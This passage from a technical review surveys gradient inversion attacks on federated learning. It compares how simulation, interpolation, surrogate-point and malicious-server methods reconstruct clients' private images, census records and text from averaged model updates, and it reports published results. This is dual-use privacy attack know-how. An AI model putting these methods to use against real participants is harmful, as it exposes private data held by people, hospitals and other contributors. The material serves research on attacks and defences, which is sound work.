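Unknown intermediate weights are not an obstacle in themselves. An attacker with candidate data can train on it from $w^t$ and compute the weights at every step. What matters is whether the attacker knows the procedure well enough to repeat it. Song and colleagues distinguish four cases, by the number of epochs $E$ and the number of batches per epoch $m$:

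| Epochs $E$ | Batches per epoch $m$ | Can the attacker repeat the training on candidate data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes, it is one gradient at $w^t$ |
| Several | 1 | Yes, every step uses the whole dataset |
| 1 | Several | Yes, the attacker can name the batches in the order the client used them |
| Several | Several | No, each epoch has a new, unknown shuffle |

With several batches and one epoch, shuffling doesn't hinder the attacker, because the attacker can label as example one whichever example the client used first. In a second epoch, the attacker has to know whether the client kept that order. For the client with two examples, two epochs at $\eta=0.1$ end at −0.277, −0.315, −0.337 or −0.375, depending on the order in each epoch.

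Even in a single epoch, an attacker who fixes the labels in advance must still guess which labels shared a batch. The experiments below also show that being able to repeat the training doesn't make it easy to invert.

### Treating all the steps as one gradient

An early response was to ignore the movement of the weights. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *AGIC*, pool all the batches $X_1,\dots,X_\tau$ that the client used into one large batch and assume that every gradient came from $w^t$:

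$$\Delta_k\approx-\eta\sum_{u=1}^{\tau}\nabla\ell(w^t;X_u).$$

They then run ordinary gradient inversion on the large batch. By the second-order expansion for full-batch steps, the neglected part has length about $\eta(\tau-1)/2$ times $\lVert H_kg_k\rVert$, compared with $\lVert g_k\rVert$ for the leading term. If $H_kg_k$ points along $g_k$, this error only shortens the update, which is harmless because AGIC compares directions using the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The error does harm when it changes the update's direction, as in the two-parameter example.

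Whether the method works therefore depends on the learning rate. Xu and colleagues used 0.0001 and advise against the approximation at 0.01. At the lower rate, with an untrained ResNet and four local steps, each on one image, the approximation was about as accurate as simulating the client's training. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 14.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.1 for simulation, and 15.4 compared with 15.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

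Most of AGIC's reported advantage in image quality comes from another change, which gives later layers more weight in the gradient comparison. This weighting raised the two scores to 16.2 and 19.1, but it is not specific to the one-batch approximation. On a trained network with larger photographs, the full method scored 10.7 and the simulation 10.6.

The approximation saves time because AGIC computes one large gradient however many steps the client took, while a simulation has to repeat every local step at each iteration of the search. With eight local steps, an attack took 6.7 minutes with AGIC and 33.2 minutes with simulation.

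### Simulating the client's training

The attack of Dimitrov and colleagues, also from 2022, simulates the client's training on invented images. After estimating the label counts, it assigns labels to batches at random and keeps that assignment for every epoch. It then trains from $w^t$ for all $\tau$ steps and measures the cosine distance between the simulated and the real update. To find how to change each image to reduce this distance, it uses automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through all the steps.

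Because the shuffles are unknown, the attack gives each epoch its own copy of every image. An image can then share a batch with different images in each epoch. To keep the copies consistent, the attack penalizes differences between epochs in an order-independent summary, such as the average image. At the end, it matches the most similar copies across epochs and averages them.

The table gives the share of 50 images per client that the attack recovered when it also had to estimate the labels. "One gradient" is a baseline that inverts the average update as if it were a gradient at $w^t$. The datasets are FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, and CIFAR-100. An image counts as recovered if its peak signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 20 on FEMNIST or 19 on CIFAR-100.

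| Epochs × batches | Local steps | FEMNIST, simulation | FEMNIST, one gradient | CIFAR-100, simulation | CIFAR-100, one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 10 | 37.2% | 35.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 51.9% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 × 5 | 50 | 55.0% | 10.6% | 54.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 48.5% | 7.2% | 46.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 × 50 | 500 | 21.4% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |

The often-cited comparison, over 45% against under 10%, is the FEMNIST result for ten epochs of ten batches. Its baseline does not simulate the local steps. Simpler simulations, without the penalty or without separate copies, recovered 43% to 46% in the same setting, so nearly all of the gain on FEMNIST comes from simulating the steps at all. On CIFAR-100 the separate copies are essential, since the rate falls from 46% to about 9% without them.

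Simulating the client's training recovered more images when the client trained for more epochs, even though the attacker cannot repeat such training exactly. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that images are easier to reconstruct if they contribute to the update several times. On CIFAR-100, averaging the attacker's separate copies of each image may explain much of the effect. When the attacker knew the labels but used the same images in every epoch, going from one epoch to five raised recovery only from 9% to 11%, while using a separate copy for each epoch raised it to 53%, even without the penalty.

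Reshuffling the data each epoch didn't protect the client either. With known label counts, the attack recovered 65.5% of the handwriting images when the client reshuffled and 60.7% when it kept the same batches. This may be because an image is easier to separate from the others in its batch when those others change each epoch. Telling the attacker which labels shared a batch raised recovery with reshuffling only from 65.5% to 68.2%. The attack also worked fairly well when the attacker assumed the wrong number of epochs. Recovery fell from 63% to 52% when the client ran five epochs and the attacker assumed 50.

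Label errors reduced image recovery more in the longest runs. After 500 steps on FEMNIST, the attacker got 14 of 50 labels wrong and recovered 21.4% of the images, compared with 49.5% when it knew the label counts.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Running time grows with the number of local steps, and memory use grows with the number of epochs times the number of images. On one graphics card, the 100-step experiments took 4.25 hours on FEMNIST and 36 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.25 and 3 hours for the baseline. An attacker can store updates and work on them later, so a slow attack may still be practical.

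### Interpolating between the endpoints

Song and colleagues try to avoid simulating every epoch. They assume that the model moved in a straight line at constant speed, so that after $e$ epochs it was at

$$\tilde w_e=w^t+\frac{e}{E}\,\Delta_k .$$

The attacker assumes that each epoch contributes an equal share, $\Delta_k/E$, of the client's update. It simulates only the first epoch, which starts from the known weights $w^t$, and searches for images that produce that share. It therefore doesn't need to know how the client shuffled its data in later epochs.

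In return, the attacker accepts an error in the direction of the first epoch's update. In the two-parameter example, with each step counted as an epoch, the attacker assumes the first update is (0.065, 0.097), when it is actually (0.1, 0.3). Cosine distance removes the error in length but not in direction.

This is close to AGIC's assumption. With one batch per epoch, the simulated epoch is a single gradient at $w^t$. Cosine distance does not depend on length, so matching that gradient to $\Delta_k/E$ is the same as matching it to $\Delta_k$. Interpolation differs only when an epoch has several batches, because it then includes the movement within that epoch.

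| Approach | What it assumes | Passes over the candidate images per search step |
|---|---|---|
| One large batch | The weights stay at $w^t$ | 1 |
| Full simulation | The guessed batches behave like the real ones | $E$ |
| Interpolation | Each epoch contributes the same update | 1 |

The experiments used a ResNet and photographs with known labels from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. With 8 images, 8 epochs and 4 batches per epoch, the attack scored 13.5, against 11.1 for AGIC. With 128 images and 32 epochs, it scored 11.7. AGIC could not run at that size because this implementation used a separate dummy image for every epoch. That seems avoidable, because at fixed weights, repeated copies of an image change the length of the gradient but not its direction.

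Like AGIC, the attack gives different layers different weights. Song and colleagues chose the weights by running 50 trial attacks and keeping the setting whose simulated update best matched the target. An attacker could do this without seeing the real images. In a test with one batch per epoch, weights that increased from layer to layer improved the score by 23.5% over interpolation alone. Much of the attack's lead may therefore come from the weights.

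They also compared the method with a simulation that used random batch orders, which scored about 9 wherever it could run. They did not test the simulation by Dimitrov and colleagues, so this score is weak evidence of how well that attack works. That attack uses separate copies and a penalty to handle the shuffles, and it targeted much smaller networks and images.

### Looking for a better point on the path

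If the gradient at $w^t$ doesn't point in the same direction as the update, the gradient at some later point may be closer. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023) searches for that point along the straight line between the starting and final weights while adjusting the images, which adds one variable to the search. In the two-parameter example, the gradient 78% of the way along the line is exactly parallel to the update. The paper proves that such a point exists for two parameters and infinitely small steps. With a third parameter of curvature 6, the gradient at the best point on the line has a cosine of 0.98 with the update, compared with 0.92 at the start.

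More recent attacks replace the line with a curve. In *NL-SME* (2025), as Ghosh and Bhattacharya describe it in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker adjusts the curve's shape during the search but still takes the gradient at one point. *NL-SME* also describes a version that uses two model states. Ghosh and Bhattacharya take a weighted average of gradients at seven points on the curve, because the real update is itself a sum along a path.

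Their comparison covers clients that ran 20 epochs (100 steps) or 50 epochs (250 steps) on small convolutional networks. The scores are average peak signal-to-noise ratios:

| Where the attack takes the gradient | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $w^t$ (2020) | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| One point on a line (2023) | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
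| One point on a curve (2025) | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Seven points on a curve (2026) | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

Moving away from $w^t$ brings most of the improvement. The two attacks that use a curve don't simulate the batches, but on both datasets their average scores are above the thresholds that Dimitrov and colleagues used to count an image as recovered. The comparison doesn't include a full simulation, so it doesn't show which approach is better at 250 steps.

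It is less clear why several points should help. On a quadratic loss with full batches, the average gradient along a path equals the gradient at the average of the visited weights, so one point is enough, though it may not lie on the straight line. Extra points can help only where the curvature changes along the path. To test this, Ghosh and Bhattacharya gave the attacker the real images and the true intermediate weights. After 250 steps, the gradient at the best single point had a cosine distance of 0.045 from the average gradient, while the average of the gradients at two points on a fitted curve had a distance of 0.014. But they fitted the curve to the target gradient itself, and the curve's control point has as many coordinates as the model, so some of the advantage may come from that freedom.

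A closer match to the update doesn't guarantee better images. *NL-SME* also learns a separate multiplier for each coordinate of the gradient. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya ran it seven times as long on the 250-step updates, the loss an attacker sees, which is computed with these multipliers, kept falling. But the true mismatch grew from 0.015 to 0.023, and the image score, which the attacker can't see, dropped from 20.2 to 19.3.

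The match also matters less if a client has few classes, because the last layer's update then has fewer independent directions. All three of the strongest attacks performed worse when the client's data contained 10 CIFAR-100 classes instead of 100. Clients with data from few classes, whose updates drift furthest from the others', may therefore be harder targets for this kind of attack.

*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) also searches for a point between the endpoints and combines this search with a generative model of images. Such a model can make reconstructions look more natural, but it doesn't provide the missing steps.

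### When the server changes the model

The attacks so far leave the training protocol alone, but a malicious server can send the client a model designed to leak its data. In *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025), every neuron in the first layer has the same weights $a$ but a different bias $b_i$. A neuron responds only to examples with $a\cdot x+b_i>0$, so neighbouring neurons respond to the same examples except those in a thin slice between two parallel planes. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's isolates the contribution of the examples in that slice. If the slice contains only one example, dividing the weight part of the difference by the bias part gives that example exactly. The server moves the planes from round to round until it has separated the examples.

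With one full-batch step per round, the attack recovered nearly all of 4,096 records of smartphone sensor data after 50 rounds. Further local steps interfere with the attack because the first step changes the weights and biases, which moves the planes. The paper suggests that the server could impose a very low learning rate to keep the planes nearly still, but leaves handling clients with several batches as an open problem.

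A follow-up, *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026), adds a check on the result. After dividing a slice further, the server tests whether the earlier slice's gradient is a combination of the new slices' gradients. The server redraws the last layer's weights each round, which changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. If two records still share a slice, their relative contributions will almost surely have changed, and the test fails. With full-batch FedSGD, the attack recovered all 2,048 census records in 11 rounds and produced no false records.

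The authors then tried FedAvg on a client with 1,024 records and a learning rate of 0.0001. The table shows how many records the attack recovered correctly after 30 rounds:

| Local epochs | 8 batches of 128 | 4 batches of 256 | 2 batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 803 | 804 |
| 2 | 419 | 647 | 863 |
| 3 | 324 | 521 | 761 |
| 5 | 259 | 403 | 547 |

The number of local steps explains most of the variation in how many records the attack recovered. It recovered about 800 or more with two to four steps, 547 to 647 with eight to ten, and 259 with 40. The check also no longer guaranteed that a record was real. Between 3% and 20% of the records that passed it were false, because the movement of the planes can make an empty slice look as if it contains a record.

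That is still an advantage over honest-but-curious attacks, which have no such check. An attacker who recovers half of a client's photographs can often recognise the good ones by eye, but a wrong reconstruction of rows of census data can look as plausible as a right one.

### Are the tested settings realistic?

Published results seem to disagree about local training. For Song and colleagues, more epochs make reconstruction somewhat worse, whereas for Dimitrov and colleagues they usually make it better. The methods explain part of this, since a simulation follows the changing weights and interpolation does not. The settings are also less alike than their step counts suggest, because the product $\eta\tau$ varies widely:

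| Experiments | Learning rate $\eta$ | Local steps $\tau$ | Largest $\eta\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.0001 | up to 8 | 0.0008 |
| Diana, Xu and colleagues | 0.0001 | 2 to 40 | 0.004 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.0001 | up to 256 | 0.026 |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | 0.004 | 10 to 500 | 2 |

By this measure, the longest runs of Song and colleagues, with 256 steps, moved the model less than a single ten-step epoch with $\eta\tau = 0.04$ did in the experiments of Dimitrov and colleagues. In that epoch, treating the update as one gradient worked almost as well as simulation. The approximation broke down only in the longer runs. The networks differ in curvature, so the comparison is loose, but both sets of results are consistent with attacks that ignore most of the path doing well when the path is short.

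The higher rate, 0.004, is probably closer to what clients would use in ordinary training from scratch. Dimitrov and colleagues took it from a federated learning benchmark that recommends it for the handwriting data. At 0.0001, a client would need about 40 times as many steps to make the same initial progress, which would defeat much of the purpose of local training. A low rate is more plausible when clients fine-tune a model that already performs well.

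Researchers also disagree about how serious a threat an honest-but-curious server poses. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that many real systems based on FedAvg are vulnerable. *Cutting Through Privacy* describes the attacks of this period as limited to batches of about 50 examples and noisy even at that size. Both descriptions fit the evidence, because each client in the FedAvg experiments had only 50 images, and many phones hold little data while hospitals hold far more.

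Most of those experiments also attacked the first round, when the network still had random weights. With known labels, the simulation recovered 65.5% of the handwriting images in round 1, 58.8% in round 6 and 38.4% in round 11. Without the penalty that ties the epochs together, recovery fell from 50.6% to 7.4% over the same rounds. Round 11 is still early in training, so results from untrained networks probably overstate what an attacker could recover during most of training.

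## What happens when an attacker inverts many clients' data as if one client had sent it?

The attacks on local training described so far all start from one client's update. In a round of three or more clients, a participant has only an average of the clients' updates. Wilson and colleagues, who first published their attack in October 2024, treat this average as the update of a single "super-client" and reconstruct all the clients' images together.

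### The attack

The attacker is an honest-but-curious participant. It takes part in two consecutive rounds, computes the difference between the two global models and divides it by the learning rate. It then creates $N$ dummy images, one for each image it believes the clients used. Starting from $w^t$, it trains the model on all of them for $\tau$ full-batch steps and adjusts the images until the simulated gradients add up to the observed update:

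$$\hat X=\arg\min_X\;\Bigl\lVert\,\sum_{u=0}^{\tau-1}\nabla F_X(v^u)+\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\,\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $F_X$ is the average loss on the dummy images and $v^u$ is the simulated super-client's model after $u$ steps. The attacker simulates the super-client's training in the same way as a real client's, although no such client exists.

| Information | Does the attacker need it? | How a participant could get it |
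|---|---|---|
| Total number of images $N$ | Yes | By trying different values |
| Learning rate $\eta$, the same for all clients | Yes | From its own training settings, or by trial |
| Number of local steps $\tau$ | Yes | From its own training settings |
| Labels of all $N$ images | Yes | By estimating them from the last layer's update |
| Number of clients $K$ | No | – |
| How many images each client holds | No | – |
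| Which client holds which image | No | – |

The attacker can test its guesses on its own images, which are among the $N$. If it knows neither $N$ nor the learning rate, it has to search over combinations of the two and run a complete attack for each one.

The experiments assume the attacker knows the labels. This assumption is milder here than for clients that train for 100 steps, because these clients take only a few steps at a low learning rate, which changes the model's predictions little.

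The attacker reduces the number of unknowns by searching for images of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them to 128 by 128 before feeding them to the model. Even so, with eight clients holding 16 colour images each, it must find about 390,000 pixel values. The raw results are coarse and have false colours, so Wilson and colleagues improve them with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One method sharpens and denoises each reconstruction, and the other searches for a photorealistic image that resembles it.

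The photorealistic images are imperfect evidence of a leak. The search starts from a random image of the right class and gradually gives it the shape of the raw reconstruction, and the attacker judges by eye when to stop. Fine details may therefore come from the diffusion model's training data rather than the victim's data. Wilson and colleagues advise against comparing these images numerically with the raw reconstructions.

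### Two to sixteen clients

The main experiments used photographs from ImageNet and handwritten digits from MNIST. The models were LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and ResNets with 9 and 18 layers. Each client took three local steps on 16 images, and the attacker used the update from the first round, when the model was still untrained. The stated learning rate was 0.003, which makes $\eta\tau$ only 0.009, so the clients' models could drift apart only slightly.

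With two, four and eight clients, the attack produced recognisable images. For all three networks, the images gradually became noisier and showed more false colour as the number of clients grew. With 16 clients, some images were still good but others were distorted or unrecognisable.

Wilson and colleagues measured quality mainly by LPIPS, which compares the features a trained image network extracts from two images. Lower scores are better. In one test with two to eight clients and a learning rate of 0.03, scores ranged from roughly 0.24 to 0.36. Sharpening and denoising improved LPIPS by 20% to 30%. However, blur worsens the score much more than invented detail does. An earlier clean-up method scored better on LPIPS than the new one, although Wilson and colleagues found its images less recognisable.

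The attack also worked when clients held different amounts of data. When half the clients had 21 images and half had 11, the results were almost the same as with 16 each. FedAvg weights each client by its number of images, so every image still counts equally in the leading term of the aggregate. But every client in the test took the same number of steps. If clients ran a fixed number of epochs in small batches, those with more data would take more steps, and their images would count for more than the super-client simulation assumes.

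A wrong learning rate did much more damage. Wilson and colleagues varied the attacker's guess from a tenth of the true rate to ten times it, and quality fell rapidly as the guess moved away from the true rate. They assume the server applies the rate, so a wrong guess makes the target too long or too short, which matters because the attack compares lengths as well as directions. Using cosine distance, as many attacks on single clients do, would probably remove most of this sensitivity. The problem seldom arises in ordinary FedAvg, because a participant trains with the learning rate and therefore knows it.

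### Simulating the clients separately

The super-client attack works less well when clients take more local steps, especially if there are many clients. This may be because longer local training makes any attack harder, or because the attacker simulates one client's training when many clients trained separately.

To find out which, Wilson and colleagues told a second attacker how many clients there were and which labels belonged to each, so it could simulate every client's training separately and average the results. They ran both attacks with two, four, six and eight clients and different numbers of local steps.

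More local steps hurt the super-client attacker but not the attacker that simulated the clients separately. The gap between the two widened with both the number of steps and the number of clients.

For a given number of clients and steps, both attackers had the same aggregate update, the same labels and the same number of images to find. So the attacker that treated the update as one client's did worse because of model mismatch, not because the extra local steps had made the data unrecoverable. It simulated one client's path, but the real update came from several clients.

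With one full-batch step, the two simulations coincide, so any advantage from knowing how the labels are grouped must come from later steps. Wilson and colleagues report how this knowledge affects image quality but not the size of the super-client divergence, so their experiment doesn't test the lemma's formula directly.

An attacker can't detect the mismatch from how closely its simulated update fits the real one. In the toy case with clients A and B, suppose the attacker knows that the pooled loss has curvature 2 and wants to find the pooled optimum, which is −0.5. After three local steps, the aggregate update is −0.193. A super-client would cover 48.8% of the distance to its optimum in three steps, so the attacker infers an optimum of −0.395. After ten steps it would infer −0.18. The simulated update matches the real one exactly in both cases because the error is in the inferred data.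 A participant's own images are useful here too, since it can check whether they were reconstructed correctly.

### Mismatch and dilution

Adding clients causes a second problem, dilution, which better simulation does not solve. The attacker has to recover more images from an update of the same size, and each image contributes a smaller share of it.

The lemma for IID clients helps to separate the two effects. It says that the expected gap between the aggregate and the super-client's update is proportional to $(K-1)/N$. This suggests that more data helps the attacker. But each image's contribution to the aggregate also shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Its length is $\eta\tau\lVert g_i\rVert/N$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that image's loss. Dividing the expected gap by this length gives

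$$\frac{\eta(\tau-1)}{2}\,(K-1)\,\frac{\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(J,g)\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert},$$

and $N$ has cancelled. More data brings the aggregate closer to a super-client's update as a whole, but the error stays just as large compared with what any one image contributed.

The table applies this to three changes that Wilson and colleagues tested. The comparison with the whole update assumes the average gradient keeps the same length.

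| Change | Expected gap relative to the whole update | Expected gap relative to one image's contribution | Images to recover | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 8 clients, 16 images each | 1.75 times | 7 times | 4 times | Worse |
| From 8 to 64 images per client, 4 clients | One eighth | Unchanged | 8 times | Worse |
| From 3 to 8 local steps, same clients | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | Unchanged | Worse with many clients |

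Larger client datasets provide the clearest evidence of dilution, because the images got worse even though the mismatch does not grow by either measure. Extra local steps isolate the effect of mismatch, because the number of images stays the same. Adding clients with their own data increases both mismatch and dilution, so the super-client approximation alone can't explain the decline from two to eight clients.

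The calculation also fits the finding that separate simulation helps more as clients join. Relative to one image's contribution, the expected gap grows sevenfold between two and eight clients. Even if most of the gap in a given round comes from chance, which grows more slowly, the error per image would still be about 2.6 times as large with eight clients as with two. Relative to the whole update, the expected gap grows by only 75%, which seems too little to explain a steadily widening difference.

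A more direct comparison would keep the number of images to recover at 64 and divide them among 2, 4, 8 or 16 clients. The lemma's factor would rise 15-fold across that range. Wilson and colleagues vary both the number of clients and the images per client, but they don't single out this comparison.

On the evidence so far, dilution is probably the bigger obstacle for the standard attack when IID clients take three short steps, and mismatch becomes more important as they take more or longer steps. If clients hold different kinds of data, part of the expected gap doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, while each image's contribution still does. More data would then make the mismatch larger relative to each image's contribution. Wilson and colleagues varied the number of images the clients held but not the kinds.

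An attacker that knows $N$ can reduce both problems, without any further information, by first subtracting its own update. With two clients of equal size, this removes the mismatch and halves the number of unknown images. With eight clients it helps little, since the number of unknown images falls only from 128 to 112 and the factor $K-1$ from 7 to 6. The published results for two clients therefore understate what a participant could do, while those for eight are probably close to what this method can achieve.

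### Recovering images from four averaged clients

Dimitrov and colleagues also attacked averaged updates, with almost no super-client mismatch, because they simulated each client's local training separately and then averaged the simulated updates. Each client held 50 handwritten characters and trained for 10 epochs of 10 batches. The attacker knew how many examples of each class each client had, but not how the client divided them into batches.

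The table gives averages over 100 aggregate updates. The threshold for recovery and the one-gradient baseline are the same as in their single-client experiments.

| Clients in the average | Images in the average | Share recovered, separate simulation | Images recovered, separate simulation | Share recovered, one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65.5% | 33 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 42.1% | 42 | 6.8% |
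| 4 | 200 | 29.7% | 59 | 5.7% |

Even without super-client mismatch, going from one client to four cut the share of recovered images by more than half, which is strong evidence that dilution matters on its own. But the total number of images the attacker recovered from one update rose from about 33 to 59.

The one-gradient baseline treats the update as if it came from a super-client that took a single step on all the images. It did badly with four clients, but it also failed with one, so most of its error came from ignoring the local steps and little from merging the clients.

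Dimitrov and colleagues did not try a super-client that takes all 100 steps. In their setting $\eta\tau$ is 0.4, about 44 times as large as in Wilson and colleagues' standard experiment. If gradients and covariances were similar, then by the lemma the mismatch relative to one image's contribution would be about 66 times as large for four clients. This is a rough guide, because the networks differ and the second-order formula may fail over such a long path. The handwriting data are also grouped by writer, so the clients are not IID. A super-client simulation would probably recover well under 30% of these images.

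The two sets of experiments suggest that averaging four clients' updates is not enough to protect their data, at least early in training. They do not show that the super-client approximation works for clients that train as long as Dimitrov and colleagues' clients do.

### Why attackers don't simply simulate every client

Both experiments with separate simulation gave the attacker information it would normally lack. The attacker can estimate from the last layer of the aggregate how many images of each class the clients hold in total, but not how those images are divided among them. If four clients hold 16 images each and all 64 labels are different, there are about $3\times10^{34}$ ways to divide them. Wilson and colleagues therefore regard their separate simulation as an upper bound, not a practical attack.

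It is less clear whether the attacker needs the correct grouping. For a single client, Dimitrov and colleagues found that assigning labels to batches at random worked almost as well as knowing the true batches. An attacker who knew $K$ could likewise simulate $K$ clients and divide the labels among them at random, though neither paper tests this. For IID clients, the expected gap depends on $K$ and $N$, not on which client holds which image, so the simulation would reproduce the systematic part of the clients' drift. It would also add random drift of its own, because the simulated groups would differ from the real ones. Random grouping should therefore help if the systematic part is larger than the random part, and could hurt if it is smaller.

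The grouping may be much easier to guess when clients hold different kinds of data. If one hospital treats only eye disease and another only skin disease, the labels show which images belong together. The super-client approximation is usually least accurate for clients like these, so an attacker would have more reason to simulate them separately and a better chance of doing it correctly.

In rounds of three or more clients, correct grouping would also show which images came from the same client. The super-client attack doesn't show this, although the attacker can pick out its own images. Separate simulation sorts the images into groups, but if the clients have datasets of equal size, swapping two clients leaves the average unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from the aggregate alone which client each group belongs to. The attacker would need outside knowledge, such as each hospital's specialism.

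### Participants who change the model

An attacker willing to break the protocol doesn't have to recover everybody's data at once. In *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues studied malicious participants who make one example stand out from the average. Their earlier paper, *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023), proposed combining poisoning with inversion.

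In the 2025 attack, malicious clients send false updates that make the global model bad at recognising one chosen class. When an honest client later trains on an image of that class, the image produces an unusually large gradient. If this gradient dominates the aggregate, the attacker can treat the aggregate as the gradient of that one image and invert it.

This approximation differs from the super-client's. The attacker ignores the other images instead of simulating them, and matches a single gradient at the current global model instead of following local training. The aggregate has to resemble the gradient of one example, but not any client's complete update.

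That condition is hard to meet in a large round. Suppose 50 clients contribute 32 images each, and the 1,600 image gradients are all orthogonal and of equal length, except that the target image's is longer. The target's gradient would have to be 40 times as long as each of the others for the aggregate to have a cosine of 0.71 with it, and 100 times as long for a cosine of 0.93. The attackers therefore wait until the model has nearly converged and the other gradients are small. Wilson and colleagues' attack instead works best at the start of training, when the model is simple and untrained and gradients are large.

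Wei and colleagues tested rounds of 10 to 50 clients, about 20% of them malicious, with an 18-layer ResNet. Their example reconstructions from rounds of 10 clients had peak signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 17, while ordinary gradient inversion scored between 4 and 7 and returned only noise. Scores of 10 to 17 are still low. On CIFAR-100 the examples scored about 10 to 11, whereas Dimitrov and colleagues counted an image from that dataset as recovered only above 19. Many of the reconstructions show the subject of the picture but little else.

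The attack could generally restore two or four images of the chosen class from one round, but features of similar images mixed in the reconstructions. This may explain why results got worse as the clients' data became less alike, since images of one class then tended to appear together. With 30 clients, the score of the example image fell from 14.5 for IID data to 9.9 for the most uneven split. More clients and larger batches also made the reconstructions worse. The attacker can choose only a class, not a particular person's image, so it has to invert every round and hope that someone has used an example of that class.

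Wei and colleagues say that the attack does not affect the model's overall test performance. Their figures support this when the attackers know the data distribution of every class. When the attackers know less, test accuracy drops by between 2 and 8 percentage points on the three datasets, even without a defence. An operator who tracked accuracy might notice a drop of that size, or a sudden failure on one class.

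In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) likewise consider a "maliciously curious" client, which manipulates its own updates to infer other participants' data. Yue, Wong and Dai also worked on the super-client attack. The 2025 method combines gradient inversion with malicious updates, and the paper reports that a misapplied defence can improve the reconstructed images by 10–15%. A malicious client still receives only the global model, so it too has to work from an average.

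A participant can also attack the finished global model instead of the aggregate update. FedInverse, a 2024 attack by Wu and colleagues, searches for inputs that this model treats as typical of a class, so it needs no assumption about whose update the aggregate resembles. Wilson and colleagues report that it works best on complex models after many epochs and is less sensitive to the number of clients, but that its images are further from the originals than those from their own attack. They compared only five handwritten digits per method, too few to show how large the difference is.

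## Do more local steps, larger rounds or secure aggregation protect the clients?

Extra local steps hurt Wilson and colleagues' super-client attacker but not the one that simulated each client separately. How much local training protects clients therefore depends on how well the attacker can imitate it. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) tested this on the updates of single clients that trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. It compared an attacker who simulated the training with the correct settings, one who guessed the settings wrongly and one who treated the update as a single gradient. The table gives peak signal-to-noise ratios:

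| Local epochs | Batch size | Correct settings | Wrong settings | One gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 11.0 |

The paper concludes that FedAvg resists this kind of attack and recommends several local steps. But raising the number of local epochs from one to five lowered scores only for the attackers who assumed the wrong training settings. With batches of one image, which require the most steps, all three attackers scored between 10.9 and 12.3, so very long local training may also hinder an attacker who knows the settings.

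All these scores are poor, even after only one epoch. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered about half of the CIFAR-100 images from smaller networks after 50 to 100 steps. The choice of network probably explains more of the failure than the number of steps.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) similarly find that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised networks, even when a client trains on one image at a time. They also check whether the match between simulated and observed gradients improves more towards the true image than in random directions, which helps to distinguish a gradient that carries too little information from a search that failed. Their conclusions cover only images and exclude attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data.

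Text seems to be more exposed. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructs sentences from the gradients of language models. It shortlists likely words, assembles candidate sentences and selects the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. On film reviews in batches of 16, it scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the originals, compared with 32 for the best earlier method. By the FedSGD formula, a batch of 16 is equivalent to four clients with four reviews each. The method also recovered substantial text from FedAvg updates across different numbers of epochs, learning rates and batch sizes.

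This robustness to local steps may arise because the gradient of a linear layer's weights is a combination of that layer's inputs. In the first layer, those inputs represent the words themselves. If these representations change little during local training, the sum of the gradients over all steps is still a combination of nearly the same inputs.

### Why local steps give no guarantee

An attacker can fail to recover the clients' data because the update doesn't determine it or because the search is too hard. A better algorithm can help only with the second problem. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies when different batches produce exactly the same update. A batch of $B$ examples with $p$ input values each has $Bp$ unknowns. If the update has $d$ entries and $Bp>d$, then under the paper's smoothness conditions some nearby batches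 must give the same update.

For a network with 82,554 parameters, 27 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain more unknown pixel values than the update has entries. Taking more local steps doesn't change this count, because the client still sends one entry per parameter. Adding clients does help, because an attacker who wants every image must then find more unknowns from the same number of entries.

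Even then the protection is limited. Zhang and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out an accurate approximate reconstruction, or a successful attack by someone with other information. The batches that the attacker can't tell apart might differ only by noise too faint to see.

Better attacks have removed some of the protection that local steps seemed to offer. Simulating long training takes a lot of computation, but the two-state version of *NL-SME* avoids replaying the training and computes only two gradients per search step. Attacks by malicious servers have also improved. The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* fails on regression tasks under FedAvg, but the follow-up by Diana and colleagues recovered a quarter of a client's records exactly after 40 local steps.

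### How much an aggregate reveals about one client

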